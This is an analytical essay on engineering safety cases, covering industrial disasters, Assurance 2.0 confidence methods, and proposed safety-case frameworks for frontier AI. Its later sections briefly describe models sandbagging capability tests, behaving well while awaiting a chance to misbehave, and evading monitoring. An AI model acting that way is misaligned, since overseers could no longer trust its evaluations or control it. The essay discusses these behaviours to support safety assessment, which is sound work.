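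*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the nail test as an example of probative blindness. A safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies to a particular instance of a test or review, since the same method can be informative in one company and useless in another.

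Rae and Alexander studied four disasters: the Boeing 787 battery failures, the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010. They listed every safety activity they found in official investigations, interview transcripts and pre-accident safety analyses. They then removed any activity that never took place, was never meant to reveal anything, or had no connection to the accident. They also removed activities that did alert people to the danger, even if nobody acted on the warning. The remaining activities should have alerted decision-makers to a cause of the accident but did not change their beliefs.

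Some of these checks missed the hazard, as the nail test did, but on Deepwater Horizon the test detected it and the crew dismissed the result. To confirm that a cement barrier was sealing the well, they lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it rose again. It kept rising, which meant the barrier was leaking. The crew decided that something else was squeezing the pipe, ran a different version of the test on a smaller pipe, and accepted that result although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. Eleven people died in the blowout.

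The cement mixture was unstable in the first three laboratory tests, and the staff similarly put this down to problems with the tests. The laboratory completed the fourth test after the crew had pumped the cement into the well.

At NASA, managers demanded stronger evidence for bad news than for good news. Foam had broken off Columbia's fuel tank at launch and hit the wing. The accident investigators found that managers required engineers to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers' software predicted dangerous damage, but they believed it overestimated damage and concluded, without much confidence, that the damage was acceptable. Less of their doubt was passed on as the analysis went up to the managers, who took it as confirmation that there was no problem.

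NASA had also reassured itself before the launch. A report accompanying the briefing slides for an earlier flight gave a 99% probability that no foam would come off that part of the tank. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights without a loss. Investigators later put the chance of a loss at 10%, ten times the 1% implied by the report.

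In Australia, the risk assessment left people less aware of the danger than before. Industry representatives told officials in February 2009 that installers had died in New Zealand while fitting foil insulation, and they discussed the need for training. The officials then held workshops with outside risk consultants, but the resulting risk register did not include training or workplace safety. At the later inquiry, the consultants said they had only run the process and that the department was the expert on the risks, while the department said it had hired the consultants as the experts.

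Rae and Alexander suggest several conditions that make this more likely. One is a strong prior belief in safety, like the conviction that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". GS Yuasa also had reason for confidence, because it had more than 14,000 similar cells in service and none had overheated in this way. Another condition is a project plan that leaves no time to deal with problems. An inexperienced analyst working under such a plan will find it easier to believe that the test is faulty than that the project is.

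The researchers rightly call these causes cautious hypotheses. They chose disasters in which investigators had already identified mistaken beliefs, and they did not compare these disasters with projects that went well. They also assumed that everyone had acted reasonably given what they believed, because they could not tell from the records whether a mistake was honest or negligent.

The idea is also hard to use before an accident. A good test of a safe battery leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged too, so unchanged beliefs don't show that a test is bad. Rae had already suggested a better question, which Bishop quotes: if the system lacked the properties it needs, what tests would reveal that? GS Yuasa scanned every battery it made for stray debris and wrinkles in the windings, and rejected fewer than one in a hundred. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show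 either defect. Scanning a battery with a known defect could have revealed this in advance.

### Safety work that leaves the hazard in place

Rae and Provan offer an explanation for why companies keep paying for such checks when they reveal so little, in the theoretical paper *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). They define "safety work" as everything an organisation does in the name of safety, from risk assessments to posters. The "safety of work" is whether the people doing the dangerous job come to harm. Some safety work changes the physical conditions of the job, but much of it consists of writing rules, showing outsiders that the company is managing safety, or expressing a shared commitment to safety.

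A company has good reasons to produce safety documents even if they make nobody safer, because regulators and customers ask for them and managers want reassurance. This work can therefore continue for years without anyone checking its effect. Telling staff to take safety more seriously may not help, because they could respond by producing more documents.

Some research argues that safety documents can make things worse. In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae argue that a written plan can take the place of removing the hazard, because people treat the problem as dealt with once the plan exists. Writing documents can also take time away from safety work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and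 little of it making the system safe.

Auditors, who ought to catch this problem, can be drawn to paperwork too. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined the corrective actions companies recorded after safety audits. Most dealt with documents and management systems, and few changed anything about the hazards themselves. This is good evidence of what auditors pay attention to, but weaker evidence about harm, because correcting a procedure can sometimes prevent an accident and the study did not track injuries at the sites.

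The Australian insulation programme shows how the harm might come about. In the programme's first eight months or so, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of the installations. They prioritised desk checks of paperwork because they were mainly looking for fraud. Officials had originally worried about fraud in a broad sense that included incompetent installers, but the concern had narrowed to financial fraud by the time it reached the auditors.

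### Whether safety cases make anything safer

None of this research shows how often safety cases fail, or whether industries that use them have fewer accidents than they would without them. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support her claim. But the figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they cannot show what changed when it began.

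Comparing countries is also difficult. Britain has an excellent record on workplace safety, but Leveson points out that it had one at least a century before safety cases became common there. She also notes that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have outstanding records without safety cases. That comparison is also weak, because aviation and submarines differ from oil platforms in many ways besides regulation.

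Major accidents are too rare in any single industry to give useful statistics. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson warns that they do not track the risk of a disaster. Earlier on the day of the blowout, Deepwater Horizon's crew held a ceremony to mark seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

Most of the remaining evidence is testimony. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by Vectra, a consultancy, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety-case regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Vectra found mixed views on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review's title rightly calls the benefits "perceived",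 since people who have spent months on a safety case may well have learned something from it, but also have a reason to believe they did.

NASA sponsored the most direct attempt to find out whether assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields. They then spent a year surveying more than fifty publications and interviewing nearly a dozen practitioners for *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017). The report lists seven claimed benefits and the evidence for and against each. It is useful for understanding what supporters believe and why, but these methods cannot measure an effect on accidents, and the study did not compare similar projects with and without an assurance case.

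Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases and support their use, found little empirical evidence that the method has benefits. They thought some published criticisms rested on false premises, but considered the concern about confirmation bias credible.

Rae took a similar position in the 2014 thread. He saw no reason why a properly made safety case couldn't be better than prescriptive rules, because engineers who follow a rule still have to ask whether it suits their system. But he was not convinced that any industry consistently made safety cases properly, with the possible exception of the railways. Cullen's witnesses after Ladbroke Grove might have disputed that exception. Rae compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50, and wrote that at some point he has to stop insisting the car is safe.

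Rae thought the field lacked the resources to find out which form of regulation works best, so he proposed smaller experiments. Researchers could test which errors reviewers are good at spotting, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how much worse they do if told that the system is probably safe. Greenwell and colleagues had planned a similar experiment in 2006, a controlled trial of whether their list of fallacies made reviewers more accurate. Such experiments would be cheap and would bear directly on the dispute between Leveson and Wilkinson about what a reviewer can be expected to catch. Ten years after Rae's proposal, Diemert, Shortt and Weber observed in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) that researchers had devised many methods for judging how far to trust an assurance case, but that little was known about whether anyone used them.

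## Assurance 2.0: a stricter way to link claims to evidence, 2020 to 2025

Greenwell and colleagues had found that authors can cite accurate evidence and still fail to support their claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed rules that would make this failure hard to overlook. Robin Bloomfield works at Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby at SRI International, a research institute in California. They called their paper a manifesto. It proposed making safety cases more rigorous, which they admitted might seem backwards when many people already saw safety cases as slow, expensive and a drag on new technology. They argued that authors who may argue in any way they like are "bewildered by choice", and that nervous authors add evidence "just in case". With strict rules, authors would know what they need and when they can stop.

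### Five kinds of step

Assurance 2.0 builds on the claims, arguments and evidence of CAE but permits only five kinds of argument step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call blocks. Larkfield, the invented company with the small language model, could use all five:

| Block | What the author does | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "No significant cyber risk" becomes "a novice with the model cannot get as far in five days as an apprentice without it" |
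| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | The novice might work alongside the model or hand it the whole job |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Results on the replica network stand in for results on real ones |
| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | Medians of two and four stages give a gap of two |
| Evidence incorporation | States what a piece of evidence is | "Thirty novices attacked the replica with the model's help, and the median novice cleared two stages" |

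Each step carries a written justification of why the lower claims establish the upper one. Most steps also need a side claim, a condition that must hold for the step to work and that requires its own evidence. Larkfield's decomposition needs the side claim that a novice has no third way to use the model. Its substitution needs one about how closely the replica resembles a real office network. Under this rule, the European air traffic study would have had to state and defend the claim that nothing dangerous happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to the next.

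Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims and the side claim are true, the upper claim must be true. Steps in ordinary safety cases are often inductive, so the lower claims only make the upper one more likely. They object that an inductive step contains a doubt nobody has named. An author who can't close the gap must at least mark it, for instance by adding a claim that reads "something missing here" and has no evidence under it, so that the gap stays visible until somebody fills it.

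This removes some bad arguments but not false premises. The Nimrod's safety case wrongly stated that the bay had a fire suppression system, and an author could have concluded from that statement, by valid deduction, that the aircraft was safe. The method therefore depends heavily on how well the evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the diagram.

### What the test measured and what people take it to mean

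In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) ask authors to introduce evidence through two claims. The first states "something measured", and the second states "something useful", which is what the measurement means for safety.

The manifesto shows why with the example of an analyst who wants to conclude that a system is reliable because it has "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count, so the measured claim has to become "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". If the test report cannot support that wording, the analyst finds out before anyone relies on the conclusion.

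Their other example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no holes. Although the figures seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, they covered only planes that had come back, so they showed where a plane could take damage and survive.

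Separating the two claims would also have shown that nothing in Larkfield's paper-only safety case connects the quiz score to the claim that the model cannot help a novice break into a network.

The connection between evidence and claim normally comes from what Bloomfield and Rushby call a theory, a separate document that explains why a certain kind of test supports a certain kind of claim, and under what conditions. In an example they borrow from Michael Holloway, an engineer at NASA, a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The safety case is that Tim is legally qualified, has had no accidents, is known for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. The father may reasonably wonder whether these are the right four points and whether they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists answer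 that in a theory of how safely young men drive, which other people could check once and then reuse. The argument about Tim would then only have to show that the theory applies to him.

Theories keep an argument short and let the relevant experts judge each technical question. They help much less in a new field. An aviation test engineer can cite an established theory of what software tests show about the code, but an AI developer will often have to defend the theory as well as the test.

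### How much a failed test is worth

Suppose that testers check whether a model has a dangerous skill and the model fails the test. All the figures in this example are invented. Let C be the claim that the model lacks the skill, and let E be the failed test. It is natural to ask how probable C is now, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the answer can be high simply because everyone believed C beforehand. To find out what the test itself contributed, they compare how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

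P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

This is the likelihood ratio. I. J. Good used its logarithm to measure the weight of evidence, an idea that came out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because the result was equally likely whether the claim is true or false. An assessor updates a belief by multiplying its odds by the ratio.

Suppose a model without the skill fails the test 95% of the time, and a model with the skill fails 40% of the time, perhaps because of poor instructions or sandbagging. A failure is then about 2.4 times as likely (95/40) if the model lacks the skill, so an assessor who started at even odds should now be about 70% sure that it lacks the skill. If the testers also check that the model is trying and that they have drawn out its full ability, and these checks cut the 40% to 5%, the ratio rises to 19 and the same failure should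 make the assessor 95% sure.

A developer might prefer to run more tests of the weak kind. If five weak tests are independent, a capable model will fail all of them only about 1% of the time, and five failures justify about 99% confidence that the model lacks the capability. But the tests may share a flaw, such as a setup that stops any model from using its tools. If they are so alike that they always give the same result, five failures provide no more evidence than one. Even a moderate chance of a shared flaw removes most of the benefit of the extra tests. The last row of the table assumes a 30% chance of a flaw that makes every model fail all five tests, and otherwise treats the tests as independent.

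| Result | Chance if the model lacks the skill | Chance if it has the skill | Belief that it lacks the skill, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one weak test | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Fails one test with checks on effort | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Fails five weak tests, all independent | 77% | 1% | 99% |
| Fails five weak tests, 30% chance of a shared flaw | 78% | 30% | 72% |

An assessor's confidence after a test also depends on their confidence before it. An assessor who was 95% sure before the single weak test would be 98% sure after it. The 98% figure would look impressive in a report, but it would mostly reflect what the assessor already thought.

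Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a similar example about ordinary software, using figures they admit they "plucked from the air". A faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, largely because the method for judging test results is poor. Testing only against specifications that are clear enough to test cuts this to 13%. Confidence that a passing program is correct rises only from 99.5% to 99.9%, because nearly all the programs were already correct before testing. A manager who saw only the confidence figures could easily conclude that the extra check was not worth paying for.

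Nobody knows the 40% exactly, but testers can estimate it by giving the test to models known to have the skill, much as GS Yuasa could have scanned a battery with a known defect. That would not cover a model that hides its ability in a way the known models do not. The manifesto mostly recommends rough answers, such as "low" or "high", and even those can show that evidence is useless. One of its examples is a tool that judges test results and performed well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, its good record is no evidence of how it handles the new ones.

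### Doubts on the record

Assurance 2.0 makes the list of defeaters part of the safety case. A doubt can start as a vague suspicion that something is wrong with a step. Whoever raised it then investigates until they can state it as a defeater of a particular claim, argument or piece of evidence.

Defeaters come in two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as "the volunteers were not trying". A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Larkfield's red team found one of these when it got the model through five of the six stages.

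People writing a safety case can deal with a defeater in three ways. They can show that it is mistaken, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeating the defeater. They can change the argument, or the system itself, so that the challenge no longer applies. Or they can accept it as a residual risk, after working out how likely it is to matter and how bad the result could be. In each case they should keep a record, so that a later reviewer, who will probably have the same doubt, can see how they answered it.

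In their paper on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters with hazards. Engineers do not judge a hazard analysis by how many hazards it contains, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn against counting defeaters too, since authors could raise the total by adding trivial variations. They prefer a systematic search. Because the argument uses only five kinds of step, reviewers can list the usual ways each kind goes wrong and check every step against that list. Reviewers can also use records of past failures and lists of fallacies like the one Greenwell and colleagues compiled.

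Clarissa, the prototype software for the method, treats each step as accepted until somebody attaches a defeater to it. This is convenient for authors, but a safety case that nobody has read would look as clean on screen as one that has survived a hard review. QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod reports without reading them, would have attached no defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators explain their understanding of the system and its problems, their opinion of the safety case, and their decision about using the system. Evaluators who had not read the documents would find this much harder to produce than a signature.

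Authors looking for weaknesses in their own work are still prone to confirmation bias, so the manifesto also proposes a counter-case, a structured argument that the top-level claim is false. A separate team could write it. That team would have the easier job, because it needs only one strong defeater, while the original authors have to answer all of them. A team working in complete isolation might attack points the original case doesn't depend on, so the manifesto suggests drawing challenges from the original claims. In 2020 this was still a proposal, with evaluation planned.

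### When to stop looking

The search for doubts could go on forever, so the method needs a stopping rule. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow one called indefeasibility from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. This standard does not require certainty. An aircraft designed to survive two failed sensors might one day lose three, and the designers can accept that risk if they have considered and documented it.

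Assurance 2.0 sorts residual risks by size. A risk above the threshold of concern doesn't count as residual and has to be fixed. Risks below the threshold can still add up. For example, if an automatic checker leaves warnings that a person has to review by hand, ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Some risks are so slight that even many of them together don't matter.

The difficulty with this rule is the word "credible". After the nail test, GS Yuasa's engineers could honestly have said they had no credible doubt that a short circuit would stay contained. The manifesto concedes that a justification stops being indefeasible if there may be doubts its authors do not know about. Nobody inside a project can rule that out, so in practice meeting the rule means that people looked for further doubts and found none. The value of that search depends on who did it, how long they had and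 whether they were free to report what they found.

### Twelve formulas for confidence

An executive approving a release may want a simpler answer, such as "we are 95% confident". Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate such a figure, usually by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers step by step up to the top-level claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA.

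Graydon and Holloway first looked for evidence that the techniques work. Most of the papers offered only an example in which the answer looked plausible. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students but used the same data to tune and test its formula. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but Graydon and Holloway doubted that the experts could know this.

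Graydon and Holloway then changed a few details in the inventors' own examples. In one, a system has 21 hazards, and the formula gives a score of 0.80 for the claim that engineers have dealt with all of them. They replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless. The score fell only to 0.77, still high enough for the safety case to be accepted, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the weak evidence. They next relabelled nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.08, and the safety case was rejected.

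In another technique, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. A third technique rated the record of hazards by whether different people had written and checked it and whether information about their competence existed, so the record could earn the top mark even if that information showed that both people had long been incompetent.

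Graydon and Holloway found such counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could rebuild, and the third had one that did not suit the exercise. (Bloomfield and Rushby, in their manifesto, credit them with refuting all twelve.) A technique that gives a few odd results might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but nobody had run the experiments needed to show it. Without that evidence, Graydon and Holloway saw a danger that a precise figure would make people trust a judgement more than it deserved.

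Describing risk in words can also mislead people. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. As an example of numbers misleading people, they cite the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers worried about the rubber seals in cold weather while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

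### From a number to a comparison

Bloomfield and Rushby's own early formulas were simple. One multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim, and the other added up the doubts. Both give very low confidence for large arguments. If every claim rests on four others, and confidence in each item at the bottom is 99%, multiplying gives 96% one level up, then 85%, 52% and 7%. Adding the doubts gives zero confidence by the fourth level.

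Modern airliners are clearly safer than that. In the 2022 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby say this is partly because the formulas are generic and ignore how aircraft tolerate small faults. A flight computer repeats its calculations many times a second, so it soon corrects an error, and backup systems outvote a faulty one.

They also describe how moderate confidence can combine with experience. Let p be the probability that an aircraft type has no fault that could cause a critical failure, and let f be the chance that a faulty type fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a critical failure is then

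p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n

The chance of a clean record never drops below p, however many flights there are, so 90% confidence in the design gives at least a 90% chance. That isn't enough for an industry with many types of aircraft, since one type in ten could be faulty. Regulators therefore also need experience of flights without failures. Test flights can justify the first six months with a small fleet, those months can justify the next six with a larger one, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby add that this works only within a genuine safety culture, and say that Boeing followed neither the spirit nor the letter of the rules with the 737 MAX. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months would have a further problem, because much of its experience would come from models it no longer sells.

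Bloomfield and Rushby accepted the low figures, saying they were "comfortable with these limitations" because they wanted the numbers for comparison. The causes of the low totals affect all parts of an argument alike, so an author can still use the numbers to find the weakest branch, or to judge whether a cheaper test would reduce confidence much. This defence is sensible for comparisons within one argument but less convincing for comparisons between arguments of different shape, because Graydon and Holloway had shown that some formulas give very different results depending on how an author groups the hazards.

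By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either formula for general use. (They had also added a sixth kind of step, for arguing that a claim is false.) Their new method depends on how the supporting claims relate to one another. For claims about separate hazards, they take a weighted average of the confidence in each. If each claim depends on the success of the one before, they multiply the confidences. If two different methods check the same thing independently, they multiply the doubts, so a 5% doubt about testing and a 10% doubt about an automatic analysis of the code leave a 0.5% doubt.

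When Bloomfield and Rushby apply their formulas to three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the result ranges from 55% to 99.7%, depending on which formula they use. An author who wants a high number therefore has an incentive to call the evidence independent. The side claim is meant to prevent this by requiring the author to state how confident they are in the independence and multiply the result by that figure. With 90% confidence in the independence of the testing and the analysis, the total falls from 99.5% to just under 90%. This overcorrects, because testing alone had given 95%, and by the paper's own rule for evidence that overlaps completely, two checks should never give less confidence than the better one.

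Their reply to Graydon and Holloway is that nobody should calculate anything until reviewers have found the argument sound and resolved its defeaters. The example with 21 hazards would then never reach the calculation, because reviewers would reject a claim that rested on worthless evidence. This answers the counterexample, but it relies on the reviewers. If they miss a problem, as Boeing's and the FAA's reviewers did, the calculation will be based on their mistake.

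### Trying it on a frontier AI argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the method on Goemans and colleagues' argument about AI and hacking. They worked in a task force at Arcadia Impact, a British organisation, and used the two original formulas because the newer ones did not yet exist.

Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment with seven components. To be 95% confident in its main claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in every component under either formula, which means an assessor would have to be wrong less than once in 140 such judgements. They thought this would be very hard, especially for judgements about future events, and expected a complete safety case to be harder still. They noted that the result depended on the fragment's structure, which required every component to hold, and that several different lines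 of argument for the same claim might do better.

One part of their study examined the claim that a developer could take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of attack. The developer would have to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more. Their confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, which leaves no confidence in the claim, while multiplying the three estimates gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example in 2025 and concluded that multiplying was exactly right here, because each step depends on the one before. Even rough estimates could show an executive that the plan would probably fail and that detection was the weakest step.

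Barrett and colleagues produced the estimates with a version of the Delphi method that uses language models in place of experts. In the standard method, experts make separate estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise. They argued that other people could repeat and inspect their process more easily than a panel's private judgement. That may be true, but repeatable estimates can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway had pointed out that a technique that always reported "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

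Barrett and colleagues also separate confidence in a claim from the risk that the claim describes. A developer can have little confidence in the claim that its model poses no cyber risk, but more confidence in the claim that the chance of damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage. Developers had to decide for themselves how much confidence was enough, without a standard like those that set this level for cars and aircraft software.

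In their 2022 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby briefly mention a more basic problem that better formulas would not solve. A safety case can only report the reasons a system is safe, so engineers who write one for a finished system have to discover those reasons afterwards. This may be infeasible for AI systems because they "lack the structure and design" that could supply the reasons. An engineer can explain why an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, but nobody chose the individual connections inside a language model. Developers therefore have to rely on tests of the model's behavior and on the safeguards people designed around it.

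Barrett and colleagues still recommended the method, because trying to estimate confidence improved the safety case even when the estimate was poor. They also wanted people from outside the developer to search for defeaters. Arcadia Impact's task force later did this with a safety case from Google DeepMind, and Rushby notes that it used Assurance 2.0 to structure its review.

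## Safety cases come to frontier AI, and safety engineers object, 2024 to 2026

Barrett and colleagues tested a template argument, written before any developer had a particular model to apply it to. Researchers had started producing such templates in 2024, when many people wanted AI developers to show that their systems were safe but few said what that would involve. A proposed California bill called for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) wanted to identify the assumptions behind such a determination, and in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* they adopted the safety case as a way to write them down.

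### Four reasons an AI system might be safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even with nobody watching it. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would stop the system even if it were strong enough to cause one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, to judge that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their models improved. Larkfield moved from inability to control when its red team got the model through five stages of the replica network.

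Each kind of argument has its own weak point. An inability argument relies on a red team to think of the strategies that real attackers would use. The team is also unlikely to find the best software to connect to the model, so it must argue that it came close enough. A trustworthiness argument can fail because the model misbehaves too rarely for tests to catch but often enough for it to happen in use, or because the model behaves well while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen narrower arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

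They also set out a procedure in which the developer first describes the whole system, including the staff and software that watch over the model, and lists the outcomes the system must not cause. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. Next it argues that each part of the system is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes alone, and finally it considers what the parts could cause together. This last step guards against the mistake Greenwell and colleagues found in the air traffic study, which omitted the handovers between regions.

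### What a developer would have to write down

Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues wrote about the safety frameworks that AI companies had begun to publish, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They thought companies would have to justify those thresholds if they made a safety case, and they divided a safety case into four components.

The scope states who can use the system, with which safeguards and for how long. One example scope allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and what software they connect to it, after which the developer has to write a new safety case. The objectives define "safe enough" as either a level of risk or a comparison. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, often aim to be at least as safe as a human driver. The other two components are the arguments and the evidence, and reviewers should repeat some of the tests instead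 of taking all the results on trust.

Buhl and colleagues concluded that safety cases suit frontier AI better than fixed rules do, because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators, and the few companies involved have the resources to do the work. They thought developers should start writing safety cases at once, but that nobody should rely on them until the methods were more robust.

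They also predicted that early safety cases would use inability arguments and that these would eventually stop working. That has largely happened for the strongest models, which now have extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

### The UK institute's sketches

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced a research programme on safety cases in August 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* (AISI, 2024) explained that capability tests were enough to rule out loss of human control over existing models, but might not be enough for much more capable models. Nobody could yet write a full safety case for those more capable models, so AISI planned to write "sketches", which describe in detail how one safety method might support an argument, if necessary by guessing the results of experiments that nobody has run. AISI preferred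 to have sketches as well as templates, which are more general and leave blanks for the developer to fill in, because it is easier to find flaws in a detailed guess.

AISI started work with two frontier AI companies and several research groups, and Goemans and colleagues published their template in November 2024. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) set out AISI's general case for the method in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*. Some of the same researchers helped sketch arguments based on controlling an untrusted model and on having AI systems debate each other. But in a February 2025 post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admitted that they still did not know how to word the top-level claim, which notation to use or how to measure confidence. That post was still the newest on AISI's list of safety-case posts at the end of the year, although its researchers had continued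 to publish papers.

Even so, the proposals were influential. Two international reports in 2025 took their definitions of a safety case from Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks.

An early attempt to apply the arguments to a real model proved difficult. Anthropic's researchers had expected to argue separately that Claude Opus 4 could not commit catastrophic sabotage, did not intend to, and would be caught if it tried. Bowman (2025), who worked on the project, said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that this "doesn't quite work". Without monitoring, current models could already do a fair amount of harm. The researchers could not rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and Bowman thought no leading company had all the monitoring needed for a compelling control argument. They ended up combining a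 few dozen smaller claims and called the result a risk report, because "safety case" implied a rigour that the field did not have.

### The objection from York

Safety engineers had offered advice from early on. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) told AISI's conference what AI developers might learn from the engineering of aircraft flight controls. The fullest criticism came in March 2026 from Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid had worked on safety cases.

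Some safety engineers argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out most of the practice. In an AI safety case, the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes that it is safe to release. In established practice, engineers identify hazards before they build anything and control them through decisions made from design until retirement. An airliner is safe to fly because of those decisions, not because a test aircraft didn't crash. Engineers also run tests, for example of what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but the results are only one part of the argument that the aircraft is safe.

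Feakins and colleagues point out that Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment and said only that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Hilton and colleagues leave the first stage of training to a separate safety case, and imply that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues expect those arguments to matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

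One of their examples shows why safety work has to start before release. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another program can check it for signs of trouble. A developer might be tempted by a design that performs better but reasons in a form nobody can read, and it has to decide whether to use that design before it trains the model. By the time the model is ready for release, testers can do little except report that they can't read its reasoning.

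Feakins and colleagues also think the narrow approach has misled other people. Bowen and colleagues (2025) rejected safety cases partly because they understood the British military standard to require only one compelling safety case from a developer, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that the military keeps reassessing its systems until it retires them. They suspect, but cannot be sure, that Bowen and colleagues got their reading of the standard from the AI literature.

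The main criticism is fair to inability arguments but less fair to control arguments, which focus entirely on how safeguards limit a hazard. It is also slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who had already recommended starting the safety case during design. They wanted developers to use a draft of the argument to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data, and then to check after release whether the safeguards worked as well as predicted. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this recommendation but call it brief, and it fills only one box in a long paper that uses deployment as its main example. Even Larkfield's better safety case has the fault Feakins and colleagues describe, because Larkfield's staff started with a finished model and never asked whether it had needed to learn so much about breaking into networks.

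Some of their smaller complaints are less convincing. They object to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators turn parts of safety cases into fixed standards, arguing that safety cases exist to avoid rigid rules. But British inspectors already compare companies' precautions with established good practice where it exists, and Clymer and colleagues proposed fixed standards only "where appropriate". The critics also fault the same paper for reviving risk cases, which the Ministry of Defence had rejected, though the ministry objected mostly to the name.

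### A claim with no argument under it

Their most telling example comes from the template by Goemans and colleagues, which divides cyberattacks into familiar kinds and new kinds. Developers can test a model only on familiar attacks, because nobody has thought of the new ones yet, but the template still includes a claim, labelled C2.2, that the system poses no risk of new attacks. The template lists three pieces of evidence directly under this claim without explaining how they support it: the developer watches for new attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case if it finds one, and can take the system offline in an emergency.

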